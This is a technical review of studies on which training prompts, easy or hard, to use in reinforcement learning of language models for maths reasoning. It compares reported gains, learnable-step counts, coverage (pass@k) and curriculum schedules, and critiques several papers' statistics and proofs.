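Training on only part of the data is an extreme form of weighting, because every prompt left out gets a weight of zero. Which problems to keep matters because someone has to write or check an answer for each one, and developers may be able to afford answers for only some of them. Researchers usually compare the options by sorting a pool of problems by difficulty and training the same model on different slices. Their advice conflicts. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, 2025) recommends collecting the hardest problems, while *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses checked answers only for easy ones.

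### The hardest tenth of GSM8K

Pikus and colleagues asked which tenth of a pool of prompts a developer should pay to label. They had each model attempt the 7,473 training problems of GSM8K five times, then formed four subsets: the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth from around the median and a random tenth. They ran GRPO on each subset for 1,000 steps, with one prompt and eight rollouts per step. The table shows how many percentage points training on each subset added to test accuracy and, in brackets, the share of steps in which the eight rollouts included both correct and wrong answers. Phi-4 is a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft.

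| Model | Easiest tenth | Middle tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 (3.7%) | 26.7 (24.5%) | 29.5 (19.0%) | 34.2 (34.1%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 (7.8%) | 24.3 (18.9%) | 34.9 (18.4%) | 39.4 (29.5%) |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 (6.6%) | 28.5 (23.3%) | 36.2 (21.5%) | 37.3 (40.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 (20.9%) | 39.4 (42.0%) | 39.4 (39.3%) | 40.3 (55.2%) |

Training on the hardest tenth of the problems added 34 to 39 points for the Qwen3 models and Phi-4, while training on the easiest tenth added only 3 to 15. But the hardest tenth beat a random tenth, which a developer with no information about difficulty would use, by only 1 to 5 points. Most of the gap between the hardest and easiest tenths therefore comes from how little the models gained from the easiest problems.

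Choosing hard problems helped more on a second task, tracking who holds which object after a series of swaps. Training on the hardest tenth raised scores by 13.6 points for Qwen3-4B, 22.4 for Qwen3-14B and 32.8 for Phi-4, while training on the random tenth changed them by −1.6, 12.5 and 28.8 points.

Pikus and colleagues also split the problems at a pass rate of 0.25 and trained on each side separately. On GSM8K, training on the harder problems, those below 0.25, gave test scores 14 to 16 points higher than training on an equal number of easier ones. The lead was still 12 to 14 points over training on the full easier set, which had about twice as many problems. On the object-tracking task, the lead over an equal number of easier problems was between 0 and 6 points, and one model did slightly better with the full easier set.

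The abstract gives a gain of "up to 47%", but the largest gain in the paper's tables is the 40.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

### The learnable percentage

Pikus and colleagues explain their result with the quantity in brackets, which they call the learnable percentage:

learnable percentage = 100 × (steps in which the group has mixed rewards) / (all steps)

All other steps have zero-variance groups, so the measure counts the steps at which the rewards changed the model. For Qwen3-4B, there were 37 such steps out of 1,000 on the easiest tenth and 341 out of 1,000 on the hardest tenth. Across models and subsets, the learnable percentage accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in the gains (R² = 0.66).

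The experiment therefore holds the number of steps and rollouts constant but lets the number of informative updates vary by a factor of up to nine. This comparison is fair for a developer who spends mostly on labels or rollouts, but it does not show that an informative update on a hard problem improves the model more than one on an easy problem.

Llama-3.1-8B provides a partial check. Pikus and colleagues added it because it started lower on GSM8K and they expected the subsets to differ less. Even its easiest problems produced 209 informative steps, and the gap between the easiest and hardest tenths shrank to under four points. In the other models, too, around 200 informative steps were enough for most of the improvement. The random and middle subsets, with 184 to 245 such steps, added 24 to 36 points.

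The learnable percentage does not explain some of the differences. For all three of the original models, the middle tenth of GSM8K had slightly more informative steps than the random tenth, but training on it added 3 to 11 points less. On the object-tracking task, Qwen3-4B had 115 informative steps on the random tenth and lost 1.6 points, while on the hardest tenth it had 144 and gained 13.6. The random subset's full range of difficulty may have helped on GSM8K, but it cannot explain the result on object tracking.

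### How much of the gain was mathematics

Gains of nearly 40 points on grade-school problems are surprisingly large for models of this size, and imply that Qwen3-14B started at no more than 61 per cent. Before training, the models failed at least four of five attempts on 34 to 41 per cent of the problems in the experiment that divided problems at 0.25. For comparison, *Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) reports 89 per cent for a later reasoning version of Qwen3-4B on GSM-Plus, a set of GSM8K problems with changed numbers, altered wording and added distractions.

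The low starting scores may partly reflect how the models presented their answers. Pikus and colleagues' checker extracts a final number from the text and requires an exact match, so a correct solution in an unexpected format counts as wrong. They also used models compressed to 4 bits per weight, which can reduce accuracy somewhat. The reported differences put the final scores of the models trained on the problems below 0.25 at about 84 to 92 per cent. Such models would be expected to score roughly that if they answered in the required format from the start.

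A formatting problem would also explain the pattern across subsets. Learning the expected format from any group with mixed rewards would help on every test problem, so a couple of hundred informative steps would produce most of the gain, however hard the training problems were. By construction, the easiest tenth contains the problems on which the model already satisfied the checker. The base model's accuracy under a more lenient checker would show how much of the gain came from formatting, but the paper does not report it.

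Evidence of transfer to harder mathematics is limited. Pikus and colleagues tested the Qwen3-4B models on the 15 questions in the first of the two AIME 2025 papers. Pass@8 rose from 33.3 per cent before training to 40.0 per cent after training on the hardest tenth, a difference of one question. It fell by one question after training on the middle tenth and did not change after training on either of the other two subsets.

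### Leaving the hard problems out

Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026), in *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, reached the opposite conclusion with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. They used four subjects from MATH, whose problems are graded from level 1 to 5. After a short supervised phase, they trained each model with GRPO on either all five levels or levels 1 to 3. They used LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters instead of the full network. In testing, each model gave one answer per problem, choosing the most probable token at each step.

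| Model | Accuracy after levels 1–5 | Accuracy after levels 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 18.7% | 21.5% |
| 1.5B | 36.6% | 38.4% |
| 3B | 47.0% | 46.9% |

Training without levels 4 and 5 took about 45 per cent of the steps and matched or slightly beat training on all levels. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better on the levels it had not trained on, scoring 29.0 per cent on level 4, against 24.9 per cent with the full set, and 14.9 against 12.5 per cent on level 5. Yadav and colleagues also trained this model on a random sample of all levels, equal in size to the set of levels 1 to 3, and it did worse than with the full set, so the gain did not come from having a smaller training set.

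They attribute the result to a "capacity boundary", a point beyond which a small model cannot express the reasoning a problem requires. Their figures fit this poorly, because a model that solves between a quarter and a third of the level 4 problems is not too small for level 4 as a whole. They also report that the two larger models often reached the length limit on level 5 before giving a final answer, so the limit caused some of the failures.

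The reward may also have contributed. Yadav and colleagues rewarded correct formatting as well as correct answers, and gave larger rewards for correct answers on higher levels. In a group where every answer is wrong, differences in formatting still produce advantages, and GRPO enlarges them when it divides by the standard deviation. Problems that the models never solved could therefore have pushed them to change only their formatting, whereas such problems have no effect under a plain reward of 1 or 0 for correctness.

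In another comparison, Yadav and colleagues trained on GSM8K and tested on the MATH problems that have numerical answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 44.6 per cent, against 39.4 after training on levels 1 to 3 of MATH and 39.0 after training on all levels. The 3-billion-parameter model also did best with GSM8K, by about three points. The smallest model did worse with GSM8K, scoring 16.3 per cent against 22.1 with levels 1 to 3. This is evidence against the idea that limited capacity makes easy problems the better choice, because the smallest model should then have benefited most from the easiest dataset.

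*Easy Samples Are All You Need* presents EasyRL, a method that trains on hard problems as well as easy ones, despite the paper's title. Yu, Zhang and colleagues took 20,000 maths problems and kept the known answers for 2,000 of the easier ones. They trained a model on these with GRPO, then had it label the 18,000 harder problems. If two attempts at a problem agreed, the shared answer became its label. If they disagreed, the model reviewed its proposed answers and the method kept only the less uncertain cases. Three rounds of labelling and training followed, reaching progressively harder problems.

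| Training of Qwen2.5-Math | 1.5B, average score | 7B, average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6 | 38.5 |
| GRPO on the 2,000 easy problems | 35.7 | 43.3 |
| GRPO on all 20,000 problems with known answers | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| EasyRL, with self-made labels for hard problems | 40.3 | 50.6 |

Training on the easy problems alone gave less than half the improvement of training on the full set. The full set had ten times as many problems, so the shortfall is weak evidence about the effect of difficulty. The experiment does support the claim that hard problems remain useful when the model supplies their labels. EasyRL's lead over training with all the known answers is too small to be meaningful. The average covers five benchmarks, including AIME, with 30 questions, and AMC, another competition, with 40. One more correct answer on each of these two would raise the average by 1.2 points, which is more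 than the lead.

### Coverage after easy and hard training

The comparisons so far rely almost entirely on scores from one attempt per problem. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured pass@128 in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, then estimated each problem's pass rate from 64 answers by the trained model. They discarded the problems that model never solved, sorted the rest into bands of difficulty, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on each band.

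Reward rose clearly on the easy bands but barely on the hard ones, even when the model trained only on those. This is less surprising because the hard bands consist of problems on which an earlier GRPO run had achieved little, so a second run from the same starting point was likely to struggle with them too.

The effect on coverage was different. The table gives pass@128 after 512 steps, with the change from the untrained model in brackets. OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems, Minerva contains university-level questions, and MATH-500 contains 500 test problems from MATH. The Llama rows come from a smaller follow-up without an easy subset.

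| Model and training set | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, untrained | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, all problems | 67.9 (−0.9) | 48.8 (−5.1) | 93.2 (−1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, easy problems | 66.4 (−2.4) | 49.2 (−4.7) | 92.5 (−1.8) |
| Qwen2.5-3B, hard problems | 69.9 (+1.1) | 53.0 (−0.9) | 94.5 (+0.2) |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, all problems | 50.4 (−10.7) | 51.0 (−0.3) | 83.4 (−7.9) |
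| Llama-3.2-3B, hard problems | 57.8 (−3.2) | 51.6 (+0.2) | 89.1 (−2.2) |

For Qwen, training on easy problems lowered coverage on all three benchmarks, while training on hard problems raised it slightly on two. The increase on MATH-500 is a single problem, and each figure comes from one training run. For Llama, training on hard problems lowered coverage on two benchmarks, though by much less than training on the full set did. These results suggest that training on hard problems preserves coverage better than the alternatives, but they are weak evidence that it adds coverage overall.

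Part of the explanation may be that hard problems change the model less. Nguyen and colleagues measured smaller gradients on them, and a model that has changed little will keep its original coverage. If so, stopping ordinary training early might preserve coverage just as well, at least on problems the model could already solve. Comparing models at equal reward or equal distance from the starting model would test this, but the 512-step comparison controls for neither.

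In *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, Yu, Jang and Yu (2026) used the same model and dataset but sorted the problems by difficulty before reinforcement learning. They sampled 12 answers per problem and called a problem hard if 1 to 4 were correct, medium if 5 to 8 were, and easy if 9 to 11 were. They dropped problems where none or all 12 were correct, took 1,400 from each class, and trained nine models with groups of 4, 8 or 16 rollouts.

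Average accuracy over 256 answers rose a little with group size in every class. Pass@256 rose with group size for the hard problems and fell for the easy ones. For the medium problems it peaked at groups of eight. Yu, Jang and Yu explain the fall by a widening spread in pass rates. If training makes familiar problems nearly certain and unfamiliar ones nearly impossible, average accuracy can go up while coverage goes down. An invented example with two test problems illustrates this:

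| | Pass rate, easier problem | Pass rate, harder problem | Average pass rate | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.70 |

The general statement uses the pass@k of a single problem, f(p) = 1 − (1−p)^k. This function bends downwards, so averaging it over problems with different pass rates gives less than applying it to their average:

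pass@k = f(average pass rate) − gap

The gap is zero if all problems have the same pass rate and positive otherwise. In the example, f is practically 1 before and after, and the gap grows from 0.003 to 0.30. Yu, Jang and Yu also approximate the gap by a multiple of the variance in pass rates. This approximation is of little use at k = 256, because it is practically zero for both rows of the example. The exact formula is still valid and shows how coverage can fall, but it doesn't explain why training on easy problems would make the model less likely to solve hard ones.

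In the nine runs by Yu, Jang and Yu, larger groups also meant more updates. Each batch had 256 rollouts, so it held 64 problems with groups of 4 but only 16 with groups of 16. Over five passes through the data, the runs with groups of 4 made about 110 updates and those with groups of 16 made about 440. The loss of coverage on easy problems may have come from the longer training as much as from the larger groups.

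### Forgetting under prolonged training on hard problems

Nguyen and colleagues extended the hard-only run from 512 to 2,048 steps, expecting that the model would eventually learn the hard problems properly. Pass@128 fell on the test sets. Average accuracy on MATH-500 also fell, which they interpret as the model forgetting easier problems. Meanwhile, pass@128 kept rising on the problems that the untrained model had never solved.

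Grouping problems by whether the untrained model solved them exaggerates both the gains on unsolved problems and the losses on solved ones. A problem with a pass rate of 0.005 has a 53 per cent chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, so even the untrained model would solve some of its "unsolvable" problems if tested again. Problems it did solve can only stay solved or become unsolved. But chance alone would not produce a gain that grows steadily with training and exceeds the gain from training on all the problems. It also would not lower average accuracy on the whole of MATH-500, where problems are not selected this way.

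The hard-only run had nothing to maintain performance on easier problems: it included no easy prompts, whose failures could have corrected the drift, and no KL penalty. The experiment does not show how much of this protection a model would need.

Nguyen and colleagues reproduced the pattern under tighter control in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. They first trained a classifier on data in which the most common digit appeared about 16 times as often as the rarest, then applied GRPO with a reward for the correct digit. Training on common digits, or on all digits equally, reduced coverage. Training on rare digits raised coverage at first and then lowered it, while the error on common digits steadily grew. A classifier that started from random parameters did not lose coverage when trained on any of the three sets.

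Nguyen and colleagues call the underlying cause primacy bias, the tendency of a network to keep relying on what it learned first. As evidence, they show that a linear approximation around the starting parameters closely reproduced the effect of reinforcement learning in four published reasoning models. The KL divergence between each model and its approximation was at most 0.13, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning mostly reuses existing features, which would favour problems those features already suit. In the long hard-only run, the approximation became less accurate as the model began to forget. The two changes may be linked, but both could also result from the parameters having moved further in total. Later measurements of gradients address the cause of forgetting more directly.

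### One hard prompt and one easy prompt

A model that forgets easy problems when it trains only on hard ones might do better if it trained on both. In *Beyond Variance*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on just two prompts, a hard one the model solved about one time in eight and an easy one it solved about seven times in eight. Since GRPO gives large advantages to rare successes and rare failures, they argue that the pair combines a strong example of what to do with a strong example of what to avoid.

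They compared it with the two prompts whose accuracy had varied most in an earlier training run, and with a set of 1,209 prompts.

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025, pass@8 | AMC, pass@64 | MATH-500, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 94.9 | 45.8 |
| Two high-variance prompts, GRPO | 16.8 | 94.0 | 67.5 |
| Hard and easy prompt, GRPO | 16.3 | 96.6 | 58.3 |
| Hard and easy prompt, weighted GRPO | 22.2 | 97.0 | 65.6 |
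| 1,209 prompts, GRPO | 25.2 | 95.6 | 76.2 |

Pang and colleagues highlight that training on the pair gave a score of 22.2 on AIME, compared with 16.8 for training on the high-variance prompts. The untrained model scored 21.5, so the pair raised the score by 0.7 points and the high-variance prompts lowered it by 4.7. On MATH-500, training on the high-variance prompts gave a higher pass@1 than training on the pair.

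The two rows for the hard and easy prompt indicate how noisy such runs are. Weighted GRPO gives a wrong answer a reward of −λ instead of 0. The paper's equations show that subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation removes this change, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The two methods should therefore make almost the same updates. Yet their scores differ by 5.9 points on AIME and 7.3 on MATH-500, more than the 5.4-point improvement on AIME that Pang and colleagues attribute to their method. Differences of this size between two-prompt runs are probably not evidence about which prompts to choose.

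The rise of 13 to 22 points on MATH-500 is more robust, since it appears with every pair of problems. Training on two problems can make a model give correct answers more often where it already reached them in some attempts, though it can hardly teach the model much mathematics. The untrained model solved 94 per cent of MATH-500 at least once in 64 tries.

### Easy problems and answer length

Easy problems usually have short solutions, so removing them may also affect how much a model writes. Bounhar and colleagues argue that a model trained only on harder problems comes to associate longer answers with reward. They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which tends to write very long answers, on a set in which they kept many moderately easy problems. They removed only the problems that the model had solved in all 16 attempts. They then trained it on harder problems in a shorter second stage.

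| | Before | After the easier stage | After the harder stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, six benchmarks (tokens) | 11,491 | 6,270 | 5,712 |
| Answer length on AIME 2025 (tokens) | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| Pass@1 on AIME 2025 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Average score, six benchmarks | 61.7 | 63.9 | 68.6 |

Answers became much shorter, with some loss of accuracy. On AIME, the model solved 4 fewer of the 30 questions after the easier stage, then regained 3 after the harder stage. The rise in the average score comes entirely from one benchmark of olympiad problems, where the starting model scored under 5 per cent with answers averaging nearly 30,000 tokens and probably often reached the length limit. Without that benchmark, the average falls from 73.1 to 69.6 after the easier stage and rises to 72.8 after the harder one.

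The limit on answer length, rather than the easy problems, may have shortened the answers. Bounhar and colleagues cut off every training rollout at 16,384 tokens, and more than 15 per cent of the early ones reached the limit. An unfinished answer earns no reward, so GRPO discouraged long answers wherever a shorter one in the same group succeeded. It would have done so even without easy problems, and Bounhar and colleagues did no run without them for comparison. Answers also kept getting shorter in the second stage, when the problems were harder, which is more consistent with the limit being the cause.

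### What each study called hard

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "hard", which covers very different prompts.

| Study | Largest model | Hard prompts | Prompts with no recorded success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pikus and colleagues | 14B | Lowest tenth by pass rate in 5 attempts | kept |
| Yadav and colleagues | 3B | Levels 4 and 5 on the dataset's scale | kept |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 3B | Low pass rate in 64 attempts, after a GRPO run | removed |
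| Yu, Jang and Yu | 3B | 1 to 4 successes in 12 attempts, before training | removed |
| Yu, Zhang and colleagues | 7B | Rated 5 to 10 on a scale of competition difficulty | kept |
| Pang and colleagues | 7B | One prompt with about 1 success in 8 | removed |

With groups of 16, a prompt the model solves twice in 12 attempts produces a mixed group on 95 per cent of visits. A prompt it solves once in 64 attempts does so on 22 per cent. Both kinds of prompt count as hard in studies that used the same model and dataset. The first kind gave steadier progress, which is unsurprising given these rates.

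The meaning of "easy" varies just as much. The Qwen3 models could solve almost all of the easiest tenth of GSM8K before training, and over 90 per cent of its groups gave no gradient. Levels 1 to 3 of MATH are easy relative to the rest of the dataset, but they include many problems with middling pass rates for a model that scores below 40 per cent on MATH overall. Pikus and colleagues thus give the opposite advice about difficulty to Yadav and colleagues, but in both studies the better subset was the one with prompts that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. For pass@1, having such prompts matters more than whether their pass rates are above or below one half.

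In the studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Yu, Jang and Yu, easy problems produced a training signal and pass@1 improved, but coverage, measured by pass@128 or pass@256, got worse. If coverage is the goal, the harder prompts among those a model can sometimes solve seem to be the better choice, as long as training stops before the model forgets how to solve the others.

All of these researchers except Yu, Zhang and colleagues chose their subsets once and kept them throughout training, so a prompt that was hard at the start stayed in the hard subset even after the model had learned to solve it.

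## Experiments that filter or reorder prompts as the model improves

Online methods choose prompts at every training step using the current model's pass rates, rather than fixing a subset before training. They must either predict those pass rates or measure them, which usually takes a full group of rollouts per prompt. They often reach a given score in fewer steps than random sampling, but many generate more rollouts per step.

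### Dynamic sampling

The standard online filter is dynamic sampling from *DAPO* (2025), which discards zero-variance groups. According to *Reinforce-Ada* (2025), DAPO replaces them by drawing more batches of prompts until it has enough mixed groups.

If a share m of groups is mixed, filling the batch with mixed groups takes 1/m times as many rollouts. At the Big-Math pass rates, 44 per cent of groups of eight would have zero variance, so filling the batch would take about 1.8 times as many.

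Dynamic sampling barely changes how much prompts count relative to one another. Because DAPO uses no KL penalty, a zero-variance group has no gradient, and the replacements come from the same pool. The average update therefore keeps its direction but becomes larger and less noisy, because more groups contribute to it. The small fixed group size narrows training to prompts of middling difficulty, even in GRPO without the filter, although *Reinforce-Ada* criticizes the filter for this narrowing.

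A fair test would compare dynamic sampling with an unfiltered run that generates the same number of rollouts. In *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Kong, Guo and colleagues (2025) report figures that allow a rough version of this test. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, using 1,024 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, and averaged the scores on six maths benchmarks.

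| Sampling rule | After 55 steps | After 110 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 43.2 | 44.1 |
| In proportion to 1−p, as in Kimi k1.5 | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| Dynamic sampling | 44.0 | 45.5 |
| Competence-difficulty alignment | 44.5 | 45.9 |

Dynamic sampling scored higher than random sampling at both checkpoints, but each of its steps took about 2.3 times as long. Random sampling could have completed more than 110 steps in the time dynamic sampling took for 55, and its score after 110 steps matched dynamic sampling's score after 55. The random run stopped at 110 steps, so it is unclear whether dynamic sampling ends up better.

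*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling with groups of eight answers used more compute without improving accuracy. However, the filter it describes can remove the correct answers from a group, whereas DAPO keeps or drops whole groups, so the result may not apply to DAPO.

### The variance argument for pass rates near one half

Stricter filters also discard mixed groups whose pass rates are close to 0 or 1. Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, offer a mathematical reason for this. They consider the best model that training could reach under a KL penalty of strength β. That model multiplies the probability of each correct answer by e^(1/β) and rescales the total to 1. For a prompt with pass rate p, the KL divergence between the initial model and this optimum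 is

KL = log(1 − p + p · e^(1/β)) − p/β

Bae and colleagues treat this distance as a measure of how much the model can learn from the prompt, and state that

KL ≥ p(1−p) / (2β²)

The right-hand side is the reward variance divided by 2β². It is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 and p = 1, so they conclude that the model learns most from prompts with p near 0.5.

The proof drops terms of order 1/β³, which is reasonable only if β is much larger than 1. Developers usually set it far below 1, and there the inequality fails:

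| Pass rate | Exact KL at β = 0.1 | Claimed lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 |

The exact distance peaks at a pass rate of about 0.1, and for smaller β the peak moves close to β. If accepted, the argument would therefore favour hard prompts. Even with a large β, the bound is slightly too high for prompts with pass rates above one half. The distance to an ideal model also poorly predicts what one update achieves, since a prompt with p = 0.01 may be far from its optimum but produce no successes to learn from.

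Prompts with a success rate of p = 0.5 produce the largest update per rollout, because both GRPO and Dr. GRPO give them the most effective weight. This is a reason to favor them, but it doesn't show whether the update helps on other problems.

### Balanced and one-sided filters

Bae and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B, after brief supervised training on 1,107 worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1. Every GRPO step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and the filtered runs kept drawing prompts until the batch was full. The scores are averages over five maths benchmarks.

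| Filter | Measured pass rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 26.3 |
| Removes hard prompts only | above 0 / above 0.2 / above 0.4 | 24.9 / 25.9 / 23.8 |
| Removes easy prompts only | below 1 / below 0.8 / below 0.6 | 24.2 / 24.8 / 25.8 |
| Balanced | 0 to 1, excluding both ends | 27.3 |
| Balanced | 0.1–0.9 / 0.2–0.8 | 28.4 / 29.8 |
| Balanced | 0.3–0.7 / 0.4–0.6 | 30.1 / 29.9 |

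All five balanced filters beat all six one-sided ones, which would happen by chance once in 462 times if the two kinds were equally good. The finer differences are less reliable. The runs that removed only the all-wrong groups or only the all-correct ones scored 1.4 and 2.1 points below plain GRPO. Either filter raises the share of mixed groups in the batch and should not hurt, so gaps of about two points may be noise. The 27.3 for the widest balanced filter also appears to be an error, since the five scores behind it average 28.1. On Qwen2.5-7B, plain GRPO scored 39.6, the widest balanced filter 39.9 and the 0.3–0.7 filter 41.8.

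Each one-sided filter keeps one kind of zero-variance group. The filter for pass rates below 0.6, for example, discards many mixed groups and may refill the batch with all-wrong ones. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence of the harm from filling a batch with zero-variance groups than of the harm from favouring hard or easy prompts.

A narrow balanced filter concentrates the weight far more than any multiplier discussed so far. With 16 rollouts, the 0.3–0.7 filter keeps groups with 5 to 11 correct answers. A prompt with p = 0.5 passes 92 per cent of the time, and one with p = 0.1 or 0.9 passes 2 per cent. Among these three prompts, the one at 0.5 would get about 97 per cent of the effective weight under GRPO. But as the model improves, harder prompts move into the range and easier ones leave it, so many prompts fall within it at some point. Bae and colleagues tested the untrained model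 on successive batches from a run with the 0.2–0.8 filter. It solved fewer and fewer of the problems, while the model in training kept solving about half.

Remeasuring prompt difficulty during training seems to help. Online filtering gave 29.8, while filtering once in advance to pass rates of 0.2–0.8 gave 26.3 when the pass rates came from the initial model and 28.4 when they came from a larger model.

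The strictest filter, 0.4–0.6, overtook plain GRPO's best validation score in less than half the steps, but it needed many more rollouts to fill each batch, and training took longer overall. Sampling noise adds to the number of rollouts needed with such a narrow range. The filter admits only groups with 7 to 9 correct answers out of 16, and even a prompt with a true pass rate of exactly 0.5 meets that condition 55 per cent of the time. Wider balanced filters passed plain GRPO's best score sooner in both steps and wall-clock time. Bae and colleagues measured only pass@1, not how the narrow focus affects coverage.

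### Keeping only prompts that the model fails at least half the time

In *ReNCE*, Zhang and Stratos (2026) tested a filter that favors hard prompts. It keeps a prompt only if at least one but no more than half of its rollouts are correct, and permanently drops prompts with a measured pass rate above 0.8. Their method also replaces GRPO's advantages with a contrastive loss, which raises the probability of each correct rollout relative to the wrong ones in its group. They trained Qwen3-4B on the DAPO and MATH problems with eight rollouts per prompt, then tried the filter with DAPO's loss.

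| Loss | Prompts kept | Average score, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| ReNCE | at least half the rollouts wrong | 63.0 |
| ReNCE | all mixed groups | 58.9 |
| DAPO | at least half the rollouts wrong | 61.5 |
| DAPO | all mixed groups | 61.8 |

The filter added about four points under ReNCE's loss and nothing under DAPO's. Zhang and Stratos suggest that a group with few wrong answers offers little contrast and adds noise. Without the strict filter, ReNCE improved at first and then diverged, so the filter seems to have helped by keeping training stable under ReNCE's loss. Nearly nine-tenths of the four-point gain comes from the three smallest benchmarks, the two AIME contests and AMC.

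The DAPO rows are more informative about prompt weighting in general. With groups of eight, the filter changes the shares of effective weight on prompts with pass rates of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 from about 24, 53 and 24 per cent to roughly 41, 59 and less than 1 per cent. Removing almost all the weight from easy prompts changed average pass@1 by only 0.3 points.

Nobody has run the symmetric filter and the half-wrong filter on the same model. The closest rule in the Bae experiment, which kept prompts with pass rates below 0.6, did slightly worse than no filter, but it also let in groups in which every answer was wrong. The two studies are therefore compatible, since both found it useful to fill the batch with mixed groups, and neither found that GRPO-style training needs the easy mixed groups to raise pass@1 over a run of this length. Some methods, such as DA3PO in *Learning from Hard Prompts*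 (2026), combine DAPO's filter with extra weight on hard prompts in the loss.

### Schedules from easy to hard

A schedule can also set the mix of prompts by training step, without measuring pass rates. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) used this approach in E2H Reasoner, presented in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*. They sorted each dataset into trivial, easy, medium and hard tasks, using plan length for Blocksworld (a planning puzzle about stacking blocks), the number of operations for countdown puzzles, and the dataset's own levels for MATH.

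Their cosine schedule starts with half trivial tasks and no hard ones, and ends with the reverse. Their Gaussian schedule moves a bell-shaped window along the four levels. The probability of drawing level k, numbered from 0 to 3, is proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / (2σ²)), where x = 3 · (t/T)^β

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps, σ is the width of the window, and β (unrelated to the KL penalty) sets how fast the window moves. A small β moves the window away from trivial tasks quickly.

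The table gives the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the hard level of each task. Self-Evolve is an earlier method that favours problems the model solves about half the time.

| Training mix | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.0 | 0.1 | 17.6 |
| Hard tasks only | 0.0 | 18.1 | 38.2 |
| Equal mix throughout | 21.1 | 18.1 | 46.3 |
| Separate stages, easy to hard | 5.8 | 31.5 | 46.7 |
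| Cosine | 0.0 | 15.8 | 47.6 |
| Gaussian, fast (β = 0.25, σ = 0.75) | 32.9 | 18.9 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian, medium (β = 0.5, σ = 0.5) | 10.5 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| Gaussian, slow (β = 0.75, σ = 0.25) | 2.0 | 17.1 | 46.7 |
| Self-Evolve | 13.8 | 17.8 | 48.6 |

On Blocksworld, the model learned to solve hard puzzles only when its training included trivial ones. The untrained model solved 4 per cent of the trivial puzzles and none of the others, so hard puzzles alone gave it no correct solutions to reinforce. It still solved no hard puzzles after training on every level except the trivial one, but solved 21 per cent of them after training on all four levels in equal parts. On Countdown, the equal mix did no better on hard puzzles than training on hard puzzles alone.

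Parashar and colleagues also conclude that easy tasks have to be phased out in time, because the model otherwise overfits to them. On Blocksworld, the model trained with the cosine schedule solved every trivial and easy puzzle, 15.5 per cent of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Over a whole run, the cosine formula gives each level exactly a quarter of the prompts, so it differs from the equal mix only in order. Starting with easy tasks was much worse than the equal mix on Blocksworld, slightly worse on countdown and slightly better on MATH. Order alone does not explain the success of the fast Gaussian schedule, because its formula also changes the totals, making about 43 per cent of all prompts hard and under 2 per cent trivial. Those few trivial prompts, nearly all of them early in the run, were evidently enough to get the model started.

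The fast schedule was best on Blocksworld and the medium one on countdown, while gains on MATH were at most 2.4 points. The main results for the Gaussian schedule use the best of the three settings for each task, which favours it over methods with a single setting. The paper reports the equal mix on hard Blocksworld as 21.1 in one place and 26.3 in another, so results also vary between runs or evaluations. The larger gains, such as the rise from 18 to 41 per cent on countdown, are much bigger than that difference.

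Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct benefited less consistently. Compared with the equal mix, the Gaussian schedule raised its hard-level score from 38.9 to 44.1 on Blocksworld and from 22.0 to 32.3 on MATH, but lowered it from 47.9 to 46.5 on countdown. Self-Evolve scored above the equal mix on MATH with both models and below it on the other two tasks. Aiming for a pass rate of one half therefore does not always improve results on a set of tasks that build on one another.

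Schedules also seem to help coverage. After training on MATH with the cosine schedule, both models had a higher pass@32 on OlympiadBench than with the equal mix (40.0 versus 33.3 for Qwen, and 30.0 versus 22.0 for Llama).

Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum needs fewer samples than direct training on the hard task, under the assumption that direct training needs m times as many samples as the curriculum's final stage. In their three-stage example, the curriculum needs fewer samples if m is above 1.77, and they set m to 1.8. Whether m is that large in practice has to be tested experimentally.

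### Predicting pass rates without extra rollouts

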